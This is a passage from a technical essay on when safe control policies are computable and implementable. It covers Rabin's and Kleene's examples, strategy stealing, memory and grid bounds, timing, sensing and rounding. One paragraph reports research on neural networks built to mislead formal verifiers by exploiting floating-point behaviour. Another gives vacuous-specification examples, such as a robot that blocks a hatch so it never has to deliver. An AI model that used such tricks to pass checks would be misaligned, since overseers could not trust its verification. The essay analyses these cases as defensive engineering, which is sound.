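- Infinitely many numbers lie outside it.
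- No program can list an infinite set of numbers that all lie outside it.

To build a simple set S, number all programs that print whole numbers as program 0, program 1 and so on. Run them side by side, giving each more and more time. When program e first prints a number above 2e, add that number to S. This procedure lists S. Any program that prints infinitely many different numbers eventually prints one above 2e, so S contains at least one number it prints. Only programs 0 to n − 1 can add numbers no greater than 2n, and each adds at most one, so at least n + 1 of the 2n + 1 numbers from 0 to 2n lie outside S.

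*Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) gives a short proof that player II has no computable winning strategy. Suppose a program computes a winning reply w(i) to every i. Another program could then print 0 + w(0), 1 + w(1), 2 + w(2) and so on. Since i + w(i) is at least i, this list contains infinitely many different numbers, and they all lie outside S. But S is simple, so no program can print such a list.

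Rabin also showed that player I can exploit any program that player II uses repeatedly. Because the program always gives the same reply to the same i, player I can try pairs of i and k in turn and will find a winning pair after finitely many plays.

The claim that player II can win has the form "for every i there is a j such that for every k, g(k) ≠ i + j". Friedman's method of extracting programs from classical proofs does not cover this form. The search lemma doesn't help either, because player II would have to check that i + j is outside S. A program can confirm that a number is in S by waiting until g lists it, but however long the program waits, it can't rule out that the number will appear later.

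### Polynomials and stronger oracles

The difficulty with Rabin's artificial-looking function g also arises with ordinary polynomials. *Computational complexity of winning strategies in two player polynomial games* (Jones, 1991) studies games in which the players take turns choosing values for the variables of a polynomial. The player who moves last wants the result to be 0, and the other player wants it to be nonzero.

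These games can be built to work like Rabin's because of a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. For every set S that a program can list, there is a polynomial D such that s belongs to S exactly when D(s, z₁, …, zₘ) = 0 has a solution in whole numbers. Player I can therefore pick z₁ to zₘ instead of k, and the rules can ignore player II's moves in between. Jones proved that a game with six moves can leave both players without a computable winning strategy. With four moves, there may be no winning strategy computable in polynomial time.

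A winning strategy can be computable even when nobody knows which player has it. In a game that Sadovnikov describes, Xerxes picks x, Alexander picks a, and Xerxes must then write (x + a)² + 1 as a product of two numbers greater than 1. If infinitely many primes have the form n² + 1, Alexander wins by trying values of a until he reaches one. If there are only finitely many, Xerxes wins by picking an x larger than every such n. Mathematicians did not know which was true when Sadovnikov wrote, but in either case a simple program wins for one of the players. In Rabin's game, it is known which player can win, but no program can carry out a winning strategy.

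In *Complexity of winning strategies*, Blass (1972) measured how uncomputable a winning strategy may have to be. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. Programs that use this oracle have their own halting problem, which requires a stronger oracle, and so on. Logicians extend this sequence past all its finite levels to form the hyperarithmetical hierarchy.

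Blass studied games with endless turns in which a program can recognize the winner after finitely many moves. He proved that one player always has a winning strategy within the hierarchy, but that no single level contains winning strategies for all such games. For any set A in the hierarchy, he built a game in which player I names a number n and player II must say whether n is in A. Both players must then write down endless descending sequences from two ordered sets, which Blass chose so that only a correct answer lets player II succeed. Every winning strategy for player II therefore gives the correct answer for every n.

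Some safety games can be won only with strategies outside the hierarchy. In Blass's example, player I's moves have no effect, and player II must keep writing numbers from a certain set, each lower than the last in a certain order. A program can check every move, and endless sequences of this kind exist, but none of them is in the hierarchy.

The classical proof that one of the two players has a winning strategy in any safety game can establish that a safe policy exists without showing how to compute it. In the version in Duparc's *Basic Topology and Games Determinacy*, the opponent is assumed to have no winning strategy from the start. From any position where the opponent has no winning strategy, the controller can move to another such position, since otherwise the opponent could already win. The controller can therefore stay in these positions forever. They form the winning region, but the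 proof gives no test for whether a position belongs to it.

### Kleene's tree and the compactness step

A safe policy can be uncomputable even if the controller has only two actions and no opponent. An example comes from the logician Stephen Kleene, who published it in the proceedings of a 1950 congress, according to *Combinatorial objects with no computable instances* (Bauer, 2012).

Suppose a controller sets a switch to 0 or 1 at each step 0, 1, 2, ..., and that all programs that take a whole number as input are numbered. The plant it controls crashes at step n if, for some e below n, program e halts on input e within n steps of computation and outputs the same bit that the controller chose at step e. To stay safe, the controller must choose a bit at step e that differs from the output of program e on input e, if there is one.

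A program can detect a crash at step n by running n programs for n steps each. There is also a safe sequence of choices, which has 1 at step e if program e outputs 0 on input e, and 0 otherwise.

But no program produces a safe sequence. If program q did, then given input e it would output the choice for step e. At step q, the controller would therefore choose what program q outputs on input q, and the plant would crash once enough time had passed for program q to finish.

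For any fixed N, however, it is easy to compute a controller that keeps the plant safe for N steps. The controller runs programs 0 to N − 1 for N steps each and chooses the opposite of every bit they output. But a program that halts later may output a bit that the controller has already chosen.

The choices that have not yet led to a crash form Kleene's tree, which has at most two branches at each point. The tree is infinite and computable but has no computable infinite path. In December 2025, Thomas C. announced a Lean version of this result in *Formalizing Kleene tree (computability)*.

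The proof stops giving a computable policy when it goes from "safe for any finite number of steps" to "safe forever". This inference uses compactness, which for such trees is weak Kőnig's lemma. The lemma says that every infinite tree with at most two branches at each point has an infinite path. Its proof builds the path from the root. At least one of the subtrees below is infinite, so the path enters an infinite one, and the argument repeats from there. A program cannot follow this procedure because, although it can eventually confirm that a subtree is finite by finding where every branch ends, no finite search can confirm that a subtree is infinite.

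In *König's Lemma and the Kleene Tree*, Bauer (2006) states the result as a failure of compactness for computable sequences. Every computable sequence of choices leads to a crash, but there is no step by which all of them have crashed.

The same step appears in the proof that the rounds of removal find the winning region when the controller has finitely many actions. If a state survives every round, each round leaves at least one suitable action there. Since there are finitely many actions, one of them must be suitable in infinitely many rounds, and therefore in all of them. The proof does not identify which one.

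Le Roux and Pauly's *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games* (2014) showed that Kleene's tree represents the general case. For safety games in which every move is 0 or 1, finding a winning strategy is exactly as hard as finding an infinite path in such a tree. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (2017) adds that any problem no harder than this is computable if it has only one correct answer.

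If a tree has exactly one infinite path, a program can compute it by exploring both subtrees at each branch until one of them ends, then moving into the other. If the tree has finitely many infinite paths, the engineer can build enough of the first choices into the program to single one out. It is well known that a computable path exists in this case, and Simpson and Yokoyama (2021) cite the fact in *Very weak fragments of weak Kőnig's lemma*. Kleene's plant must therefore have infinitely many safe sequences, so having more safe choices can make a safe policy harder to compute.

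How hard a strategy is to obtain depends strongly on the permitted moves. Logicians measure this difficulty by the axioms needed to prove that one of the players can win, beyond a basic system that roughly covers what programs can construct. *Binary Choice Games and Arithmetical Comprehension* (Aguilera and Kouptchinsky, 2025) lists several such results and adds the one in the second row. The result for safety games comes from *Determinacy and reflection principles in second-order arithmetic* (2022).

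| Permitted moves | Kind of game | What the axioms must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | winner clear after finitely many moves | infinite paths in binary trees |
| at most two whole numbers, which vary from turn to turn | winner clear after finitely many moves | solutions to halting problems |
| any whole number | fixed number of moves, three or more | solutions to halting problems |
| any whole number | winner clear after finitely many moves | halting problems stacked beyond every finite level |
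| any whole number | safety game | halting problems stacked beyond every finite level |

In the first two rows, players have at most two legal moves each turn. In the second row, however, they may not know which numbers are legal. A program can check any particular number, but it may be unable to determine whether a second legal move exists.

Compactness causes the same loss in continuous time. Giuseppe Peano proved that the equation y′ = f(t, y) has a solution whenever f is continuous. A standard proof computes approximate solutions with ever smaller time steps, then uses compactness to obtain a limit. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) describes a 1979 example by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards in which f is computable in polynomial time, but no solution starting at y(0) = 0 is computable on any interval of time. *The failure in computable analysis of a classical existence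 theorem* (Aberth, 1971) had already given an equation without a computable solution. Peano's theorem is equivalent to weak Kőnig's lemma, and *Relating the Computational and Logical Difficulty of Solving ODEs* (2026) concludes that a computable equation always has at least one solution from which the halting problem cannot be computed.

The equation of Pour-El and Richards has more than one solution. If a computable equation has only one solution, that solution is computable. Most models in control theory have only one solution because they limit how sharply the rate of change can vary with the state. Even then, a program may be unable to compute how long the solution lasts before it grows without limit.

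### Winning by strategy stealing

A finite game always has a computable winning strategy, because a program can try every possible play. The sceptic's objection is then about cost.

In Hex, two players take turns colouring hexagonal cells on a board. Red tries to connect the top to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left side to the right. A full board always has exactly one winner. John Nash showed that the first player has a winning strategy. If the second player had one instead, the first player could colour any cell and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Whenever the strategy required a cell the first player already had, they could colour any empty cell instead, since an extra cell never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible. This argument, called strategy stealing, does not reveal a winning first move.

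Chomp is played on a chocolate bar whose bottom-left square is poisoned. Players take turns picking a square and eating it along with everything above it and to its right. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The first player can always win if the bar has more than one square. Suppose they start by eating only the top-right square. If that doesn't win, the second player has a winning reply. The first player could have opened with that same move, because it also removes the top-right square and so leaves the same position. One of these two openings therefore wins, but the proof doesn't show which.

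Duparc describes an explicit strategy for square bars of at least two by two. The first player eats everything except the left column and the bottom row, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Other rectangular bars lack this symmetry.

A constructive proof doesn't guarantee a practical program. Constructive mathematicians can accept the proof for Chomp because a program can decide whether the second player has a winning reply, but the program they would extract decides this by searching through the possible plays. Such a search can be too large to run. In Hex, each of the 121 cells on an 11-by-11 board is red, blue or empty, which gives about 5 × 10⁵⁷ combinations.

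Bodwin and Grossman (2019) proved in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* that finding the winning move is PSPACE-hard for two classes of games that include Hex and Chomp. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The best known algorithms for the hardest of these problems take exponential time.

Bodwin and Grossman's proof for games like Chomp is simple. In a poset game, some pieces lie below others, and a player who takes a piece also removes everything below it. A player with no piece left to take loses. Daniel Grier had proved that deciding who wins such games is PSPACE-hard. Bodwin and Grossman add one piece, m, below all the others. Every move removes m, so strategy stealing shows that the first player can now win. Taking m alone leaves the original game with the opponent to move. This wins exactly when the second player can win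 the original game, and in that case no other first move wins. A fast method for finding a winning move would therefore also decide who wins any poset game.

Hex belongs to a class of games in which two players claim elements of a set. Each player has a family of winning combinations and tries to complete one of them. The two families must be the same apart from relabelling. Finding the winning first move is PSPACE-hard even if the families are identical and no draw is possible.

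These results do not show that Hex or Chomp itself is hard from the opening position. Bodwin and Grossman explain that the usual methods are unlikely to prove this, because the input is only the size of the board. They also leave open whether a small circuit could play Hex perfectly, even if finding that circuit is hard.

A fast strategy may exist even when a proof that a player can win is non-constructive. *Scenic trails ascending from sea-level Nim to alpine chess* mentions von Neumann's game Hackendot. A strategy-stealing argument shows that the first player can win, and Úlehla found a polynomial strategy for the game in 1980.

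The same survey describes a game in which the theoretical loser wins in practice. The first player picks a composite number, and the second must write it as a product of two numbers greater than 1. The second player can always do this in theory, but if the first player picks the product of two very large primes, no known method on an ordinary computer can find the factors in a reasonable time.

### How much a controller must remember

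A policy can also be too large to store. Suppose that the environment sends words of n bits, and announces each with a signal h. It later sends a signal q exactly once, followed by a final word, and never sends h again from then on. One step after the final word, the controller must answer "yes" if it has received that word before, and otherwise "no". With b for the input bit and a for the answer "yes", the requirement in temporal logic is

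F(q ∧ Xⁿ⁺¹ a) ↔ F(h ∧ the conjunction, for i = 1 to n, of (Xⁱ b ↔ F(q ∧ Xⁱ b))).

Here Xⁱ means "i steps later". The right-hand side is true if some announced word matches the final word bit for bit. The formula's length grows roughly as n².

Every correct controller needs at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. There are 2ⁿ possible words, and the environment may send any set of them before the signal q. Suppose two different sets left the controller in the same state. Some word belongs to only one of them. If that word came next, the controller would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Each set therefore needs its own state.

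Pnueli and Rosner's doubly exponential bound is on the time needed to decide whether a controller exists. The limit from this argument applies to the controller itself, so better solvers cannot remove it.

Counting states can make a controller seem larger than it is. To record which words have arrived, a controller needs only one bit of memory for each of the 2^n possible words. For n = 20, this takes 128 kilobytes, even though the controller has more than 2^1,000,000 states. The memory grows to 137 gigabytes for n = 40 and 144 petabytes for n = 60, where the formula has about 4,000 operators.

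### Grids in many dimensions

A policy for a plant with real-valued variables may be too large even if it needs no memory. Programs often compute the winning region on a grid, as in the Hamilton-Jacobi method, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. The table assumes 100 values per variable, 4 bytes per cell and a computer that processes a billion cells per second.

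| Variables | Cells | Storage | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes | 10 microseconds |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes | 0.1 seconds |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 40 petabytes | 116 days |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes | 32 million years |

The last row matches the twelve variables of a drone. Halving the width of the cells would multiply their number by 2¹², or 4,096.

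Some of this computation comes from using a grid. A quadratic barrier function of twelve variables has only 78 second-degree coefficients, so if one exists, it can describe a safe set in a few lines. But no method can be fast for every plant unless PSPACE-hard problems have fast solutions. A poset game with n pieces is a plant with n on-off variables, one for each piece, so a fast general method would have to solve poset games quickly too.

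### Problems that escape

Defenders of the constructive approach can reply that real controllers are finite. Twelve sensors with 16-bit readings can produce only 2¹⁹² combinations, so a finite game can describe everything the controller receives at one moment. This rules out Rabin's and Kleene's examples, but 2¹⁹² is about 6 × 10⁵⁷, so the amount of computation remains a problem.

The search lemma gives an exact criterion for infinite games in which states and actions are whole numbers or other data that a program can compare exactly. In these games, a computable policy that is safe forever from a given start exists exactly when some set of histories (records of all states and actions so far) contains the start and meets the lemma's conditions. The lemma turns any such set into a policy. Conversely, if there is such a policy, the histories in which every action is the one it would have chosen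 form such a set. A program can check whether a history belongs to this set, and only the policy's own action keeps the history in it.

The set can be much smaller than the winning region. For example, the designer of a vehicle that always brakes at half strength does not need to compute the region for full braking. Kleene's plant has no suitable set of any size, so it has no certificate that a program can evaluate.

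Infinite games can have computable strategies. Poonen reports a theorem by Brumleve, Hamkins and Schlicht that a program can decide whether White can force mate within n moves in chess with finitely many pieces on an infinite board. This is possible because the question translates into a statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, and a program can decide all such statements. If White can force mate within n moves, a program can also find the moves to play, by trying White's moves until it finds one that leaves a mate within n − 1 moves whatever Black does. A queen may have infinitely many moves, but the search ends because a suitable move exists. In 2012, Poonen listed the same decision problem with no limit on the number of moves as unsolved.

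For many physical plants, a small safety margin is enough to make a policy computable. Suppose that the states lie in a bounded region, that there are finitely many actions, and that moving a state by δ moves the next state by at most Lδ. Suppose also that some policy would keep the plant at least ε away from every unsafe state, even if an extra push of up to ε moved it at every step. A finite grid can have a point within δ of every state, with δ small enough that (L + 1)δ ≤ ε. The controller can then round each state to the nearest grid point and use the policy's action for that point. Rounding before the step changes the outcome by at most Lδ, and rounding after it adds at most δ. The total is at most ε, which the policy can withstand, so the finite game on the grid points is winnable and a program can solve it.

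So if a bounded plant of this kind has a safe policy but no computable one, none of its safe policies has such a margin. The grid can still be very large. For L = 2 and ε = 0.03, δ can be 0.01, so a variable with a range of 2 units needs about 100 values. With twelve such variables, the program would again need 10²⁴ cells.

Even in Rabin's game, a program that makes random choices can do well for some functions g. Suppose the construction of S adds a number from program e only if it is above 2ᵉ instead of 2e. The set is still simple, but only programs 0 to 19 can add numbers below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). So if i is below 48,000 and player II picks j at random from the numbers below a million, player II loses with probability at most 20 in a million. For other simple sets, the numbers outside S are so rare that this kind of guessing fails.

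Changing the specification can reduce the memory needed much further. For n = 60, a controller that answers questions about all earlier words needs 144 petabytes, but one that only has to remember the last ten words needs little more than 600 bits. GR(1) specifications also help, because the designer can see from their explicit state space how much memory the requirement needs.

### How to tell where a problem falls

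An engineer can show that a safe policy is computable by presenting a controlled invariant set and a program that tests membership and checks actions. Failure to find such a policy doesn't show that none is computable. That requires a proof that any safe policy could be used to solve a problem no program can solve, such as listing infinitely many numbers outside a simple set. The proof usually needs a plant that can simulate arbitrary programs, so unbounded counters and requirements that depend on exact real numbers are warning signs that a safe policy may not be computable.

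A single plant can lack a computable policy even though every single yes-or-no question is decidable. Poonen points out that some algorithm answers any such question correctly, even if nobody knows which one. For example, if the question is whether a given player can win a particular game, either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no" is correct. A policy for an infinite game has to answer infinitely many questions, and Rabin's game shows that there may be no program that answers them all.

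A small policy with a verified certificate shows that a plant can be controlled safely with modest computing resources, even if the plant belongs to a class for which finding a safe policy is PSPACE-hard. Hardness results apply to whole classes of problems, so they limit general-purpose tools but don't show that any particular plant is difficult. Proving a lower bound for one specification requires an argument about that specification, such as a count of the histories that every correct controller must tell apart.

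## Does the policy survive sampling, delay, limited sensing and rounding?

A policy can fail on a physical machine even if a small program can compute it quickly. Many proofs assume that the controller can act at any instant, has access to the exact state and calculates with exact real numbers. Physical controllers take measurements at intervals, act after a delay, measure only part of the state and round their results.

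### Infinitely many actions in one second

Researchers often model timing with timed automata, which are state machines with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can test the clocks or reset them to zero. Asarin and colleagues proved that safety games on timed automata are decidable. The rounds of removal always stop because the tests can distinguish only finitely many zones of clock values.

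In continuous time, a controller can also win without preventing a failure if it takes infinitely many actions in a finite time, which is called Zeno behaviour. Suppose a boiler bursts after one second whatever the controller does. A controller that flips an unrelated switch at 1/2 second, 3/4 second, 7/8 second and so on makes infinitely many moves before the boiler bursts. If winning depends only on the states after each move, this controller wins, because every move comes before the explosion.

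Researchers rule out Zeno runs in several ways. Asarin and colleagues require every cycle of the automaton to reset some clock and to contain a transition that must wait for that clock. Others add a second goal, that time must always advance by another unit. Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli (2011), in *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata*, call Zeno runs physically meaningless and use an extra clock to enforce a minimum delay between any two transitions.

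### Controllable, but at no fixed rate

Excluding Zeno behaviour isn't enough. Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin (2002), in *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems*, gave a timed automaton that a controller can keep safe forever, but only by acting faster and faster. It has three clocks, x, y and z, and repeats three steps:

1. Wait until x = 1, then reset x.
2. Wait until y = 1, then reset z.
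3. Pause until z is above 0, then reset y and start again. If x has reached 1 by then, the system fails.

Suppose a round starts with y = 0 and some value of x below 1. Step 1 takes 1 − x seconds, so y is then 1 − x. Step 2 takes the remaining x seconds, which brings x back to its value at the start of the round. The pause in step 3 is then added to x. The pauses therefore accumulate, and their total has to stay below 1 forever. Halving the pause each time achieves this:

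| Round | x at the start | Pause | x at the end | Length of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 seconds |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 1/4 seconds |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1 1/8 seconds |

This is not Zeno behaviour, because every round lasts more than a second and contains only three actions. For the same reason, limiting the number of actions per second would not exclude it. But a controller that acts only every hundredth of a second cannot pause for less than that, so its pauses add up to one second within 100 rounds and it fails. A faster processor would delay this failure but not prevent it.

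An engineer can avoid the problem by fixing the sampling rate first, because an algorithm can then decide whether a controller exists at that rate and construct one if it does. Cassez and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether there is any rate at which a controller exists. The automaton in their proof stores a whole number as the gap between two clocks, measured in sampling periods, and adds 1 by waiting for one period. With b periods per second it can count up to b, so a higher rate gives it more memory. Deciding whether some rate is high enough therefore means deciding whether some amount of memory is enough for a program, without knowing in advance how much it needs.

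*Robustness in Timed Automata*, by Bouyer, Markey and Sankur, summarizes what is known differently. It credits the 2002 paper with a proof that reachability at an unknown rate is undecidable, and cites a later proof that safety is decidable. The two results probably differ in what they mean by sampling. In the 2002 model, a transition follows every sampling period, which makes exact counting possible. If any number of periods may pass between transitions, the automaton cannot force a wait of exactly one period.

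### A proof with the delay built in

One reply is to include the delay in the proof. In *Almost ASAP Semantics*, which first appeared in 2004, De Wulf, Doyen and Raskin let engineers design a controller as if it reacted instantly, then verify it under weaker assumptions. For some number Δ, the controller may

- take an action up to Δ seconds after it is due,
- notice an event up to Δ seconds after it happens, and
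- treat a clock test as true up to Δ seconds too early or too late.

A proof for one value of Δ also holds for every smaller value, so a faster computer is never less safe. If the controller is correct for some Δ above zero, a simple program can implement it. The program repeatedly reads the clock and the sensors, takes an action if one is due, and starts again. Suppose each repetition takes at most L seconds and the computer's clock ticks every P seconds. Then everything the program does is allowed in the verified model, provided that

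3L + 4P < Δ.

In their example, a controller sends a signal every second, waits for the plant's reply and must answer it before a deadline. With a deadline of 1 second, the controller is correct only for Δ = 0, so no computer can run it safely. With a deadline of 2 seconds, it is correct for every Δ below 1/3 of a second, or about 333 milliseconds. De Wulf and colleagues considered a Lego Mindstorms robot with L = 6 milliseconds and P = 1 millisecond, so 3L + 4P is 22 milliseconds. The robot's clock may also run up to 1% fast or slow, which raises the requirement to about 63 milliseconds under their formula for drifting clocks. That is still far below the limit. Their paper *Systematic Implementation of Real-Time Models* describes tools that verify such controllers and generate code from them.

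A safety proof without this tolerance can fail with any timing error, however small. Bouyer and colleagues illustrate this with two clocks, x and y. In each round, the system resets x when x is at most 2, then resets y when y is at least 2. The first round starts with x = 1 and y = 0. The system can enter a forbidden state only if x is 0 at the start of a round, and with exact timing x is always at least 1 at that point. But if the first reset comes δ seconds too late and the second δ seconds too early, x is 1 − 2δ at the start of the next round. (The survey's text swaps early and late, but its result requires this order.) With an error of a thousandth of a second at each reset, x can fall to 0 in 500 rounds.

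In theory, checking whether safety survives some small error is no harder than ordinary verification. Bouyer and colleagues report that both problems are PSPACE-complete for timed automata whose clock tests include their end points, but that efficient algorithms were still missing. Other work builds the tolerance into synthesis. *Robust Controller Synthesis in Timed Automata* (Sankur, Bouyer and colleagues, 2013) gives a condition on the automaton's graph that determines whether a controller can succeed despite small changes to its timing. Oualhadj and Reynier extended timed games so that an opponent chooses the clock errors.

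### Reacting to the opponent's current move

Some proofs rely on a controller that can react to the disturbance at the same instant. Suppose a system's safety margin m starts at 1. At every moment, the control and the disturbance are each either left or right. The margin stays constant while they match and falls at rate 1 while they differ. A controller that instantly copies the disturbance keeps m at 1 forever.

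A controller that holds each choice for a millisecond loses the whole margin in one second, because the disturbance can take the opposite side every time. Sampling faster doesn't help, because the disturbance can still respond to the choice the controller has just made, however short the interval.

The two outcomes correspond to two ways of combining the players' choices. If the controller chooses first, the best rate of change it can guarantee is

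max over u of min over w = −1.

If it chooses second, the rate is

min over w of max over u = 0.

Game theorists often let a player's current move depend on everything the opponent has done up to and including the present. Such a strategy is called nonanticipative because it doesn't use future moves, but it still lets the player choose second. In the Hamilton-Jacobi equation given earlier for the largest safe region, the controller chooses first and so doesn't have this advantage. A proof that lets the controller choose second may describe a policy that no sampled controller can imitate.

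Both orders give the same result when the input and the disturbance act through separate terms, which is a case of Isaacs' condition. Nikolai Krasovskii and Andrei Subbotin showed that under this condition, a sampled controller can get as close as desired to the game's value by measuring often enough. For example, let x′ = u + w, with u between −1 and 1 and w between −1/2 and 1/2. A controller that reacts instantly can hold x at 0 by choosing u = −w. One that measures x every h seconds and pushes towards 0 at full strength can overshoot by at most 1.5h. With h = 0.01, it keeps x within 0.015 of zero once x gets there.

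### States the sensors cannot tell apart

A vehicle cannot stop before reaching a block that covers either the left or the right half of the road. If the controller knows which half is blocked, it can steer to the other one. But if the only sensor measures the distance to the block, its readings are the same in both cases, so any policy based on them steers the same way in both and crashes in one. No such policy is safe, even though every state has a safe action. The search lemma does not apply, because the program cannot determine which state it should check.

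Cassez and colleagues mention a furnace whose sensor signals only when the temperature reaches a multiple of a fixed number of degrees. Suppose the temperature must stay between 51 and 69 degrees, and the controller can switch between heating and cooling only when it gets a signal. If the sensor signals at every multiple of 5, the controller can start cooling at 65 and heating at 55. If it signals only at multiples of 10, the only signal inside the range comes at 60. The next comes at 70 if the furnace is heating or 50 if it is cooling, when the temperature has already left the range. A timer could replace the missing signals if the engineer knew how fast the temperature changes.

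For a finite plant with finitely many readings, the problem is still decidable. The controller keeps a list of every state that fits its actions and readings so far. The possible lists are the positions of a new safety game, which the controller loses as soon as its list contains an unsafe state. The ordinary algorithm solves this game and extracts a policy, which needs memory to store the current list.

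The number of lists of possible states grows exponentially with the number of states in the plant. A plant with 20 states has about a million lists, and one with 40 has about a trillion. John Reif showed in 1984 that solving games with partial observation is complete for exponential time, so no method avoids this growth in every case. For timed automata, Patricia Bouyer, Deepak D'Souza and colleagues proved in 2003 that control under partial observation is undecidable, though it becomes decidable if the engineer fixes the controller's clocks and their precision in advance.

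### Controllers that see different inputs

Two controllers that observe different inputs can be much harder to design than one. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether two finite-state controllers can jointly satisfy a temporal logic specification when each receives only its own input and they cannot communicate.

The idea is to force the controllers to simulate an arbitrary computer program. Each receives a start signal at a time the other doesn't know. It must then print the program's successive memory states, beginning with the first and ending with one in which the program has halted. The specification compares the two outputs in two cases:

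- If both controllers start together, their outputs must be identical.
- If one starts a single memory state ahead, each state it prints must be the correct successor of the state the other is printing.

Neither controller has the information to determine which comparison applies, so neither can adapt a false printout to the other's timing, and both must print the true computation to be safe. Suitable controllers therefore exist exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. A single controller that received both start signals could determine which comparison applied, so it could satisfy the specification with false printouts.

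Pnueli and Rosner also found arrangements where synthesis remains decidable, such as a pipeline in which each controller passes its output to the next. The computation can still take far longer than doubly exponential time.

### Real numbers on paper, floating point in the machine

As with JSyn's C programs, rounding can break a policy that is correct over the real numbers. Near 100 million, single-precision floating-point numbers are 8 apart. Take the plant x′ = x + u with the policy

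u = −2(relu(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000).

For any realistic x, this is exactly −2x, so the closed loop is x′ = −x, which settles at 0. In single precision, however, the sum rounds to 100,000,000 whenever x is between −4 and 4, so the policy outputs 0 and x moves away from 0.

Researchers have produced the same effect in published networks. Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that very large numbers inside a network can make a supposedly exact verifier miss faulty behaviour. Jia and Rinard (2021) took image classifiers that a verifier had certified against small changes to an image, and found changes within the certified limits that made the running classifier give a wrong answer.

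Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity pointed out in 2025 that even verifiers that account for their own rounding bound the exact result of the network. The deployed program computes a different result, which can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. They built networks that detect such details of the computation and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. One remedy is to verify the program that will run. Manino and colleagues published a benchmark for this in 2025, with networks written as C code, but existing software verifiers solved only a small part of it.

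Another remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and require the safety proof to tolerate it. In single precision, whatever the order of addition, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸ × (n − 1) times the total of their absolute values. For 256 numbers whose absolute values total 10, that is about 0.00015. For the sum in the faulty policy, the limit is about 6, which exposes the problem before anyone runs the program. A verifier has to carry such limits through every layer, and they grow from layer to layer. In integer arithmetic, the order of addition does not affect the sum if no result exceeds the available range.

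### How much error a margin absorbs

The remedy for all of these errors except missing information is to prove more than safety requires. In the same plant, x′ = x + u, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the motor limits u to between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the ordinary policy u = −2x, applied exactly, moves the state inwards at speed 1. Any inward speed would be enough, and the difference is the margin.

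Suppose the sensor is wrong by at most e, the measurement in use is at most τ seconds old, and rounding changes the computed input by at most r. Inside the safe region, x changes at a rate of at most 3, so the value the policy uses differs from the true state by at most e + 3τ. The policy doubles this error. The state still moves inwards at the boundary if

2(e + 3τ) + r < 1.

The age τ includes both the sampling interval and the time for measuring and computing. If rounding is negligible, each sensor error leaves room for a certain delay:

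| Sensor error e | The measurement must be newer than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 167 milliseconds |
| 0.1 | 133 milliseconds |
| 0.3 | 67 milliseconds |
| 0.5 | no delay is tolerable |

With a sensor error of 0.1, a controller that samples every 100 milliseconds and takes another 20 milliseconds to respond is safe. The policy with the large constants is unsafe even with a perfect sensor and no delay, because at x = 1 it outputs 0 instead of −2, so r is 2.

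*Solvability of Approximate Reach-Avoid Games* (Gleirscher, 2025) uses a similar condition for a vehicle that must reach a goal between obstacles. If the disturbance can push the vehicle by up to δ during one step of delay, and the narrowest gap the vehicle must pass through has width w, the controller can tolerate n late observations as long as nδ ≤ w. With δ = 0.2 metres and w = 0.7 metres, it can tolerate three. The theorem also requires that the controller can counteract every permitted disturbance.

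A larger margin leaves the controller less freedom, because it has to keep further from the boundary or push back harder. Some plants allow no margin at all. In Cassez and colleagues' automaton, for example, the system fails if the pauses have any minimum length, however short.

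## Does the proof describe the real system? Models, specifications and general AI

A margin protects a policy against errors whose size the engineer knows. It doesn't help when the specification describes the wrong behavior or the model leaves something out, and the controller can then meet the proof's guarantee exactly and still be useless.

### A robot that blocks its own hatch

A robot passes parcels to a worker through a hatch. At each step the worker can open the hatch or leave it shut, but the flap swings out towards the robot and needs a metre of free space. If the robot stands back, its arm can push a parcel through the open hatch. If it rolls up against the flap, the hatch cannot open. The robot can deliver nothing unless the worker opens the hatch, so the engineer writes an assumption and a guarantee, where GF again means "infinitely often":

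GF open → GF delivered.

One policy that satisfies this specification has the robot stand back and deliver a parcel every time the hatch opens. Another has it roll up against the flap and stay there, which keeps the hatch from ever opening. The assumption is then false, so the implication is true and the policy satisfies the specification vacuously. A synthesis algorithm has no basis for rejecting this policy, and one that looks for the smallest circuit may well select it, because a robot that never moves again doesn't need to read the state of the hatch.

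The designer can detect the problem by replacing the guarantee with "false" and solving the game again. If the controller still wins, it can make the assumption fail by itself. Maoz and Ringert studied such checks in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (2016). For the robot, a better assumption removes the loophole:

GF (open ∨ blocked) → GF delivered.

If a robot blocks the hatch, the assumption is now true, so the robot would have to deliver parcels, which it can't do. The policy that stands back still wins.

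Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019), keep the formula and instead require the controller to always leave the environment some way to meet its assumptions. The blocking policy fails this requirement as soon as the robot reaches the flap.

A specification that assumes something never happens needs another repair. Suppose it assumes that nobody ever presses the emergency stop, and guarantees that the robot never exceeds its speed limit. If driving fast at a worker is certain to make the worker press the stop, the specification allows the robot to speed, because the press will break the assumption a moment later. The designer can rule this out by requiring the robot to obey the limit at every step until the assumption has failed. After it fails, the specification still permits anything, so the most important guarantees should depend on as few assumptions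 as possible.

### Proofs of too little

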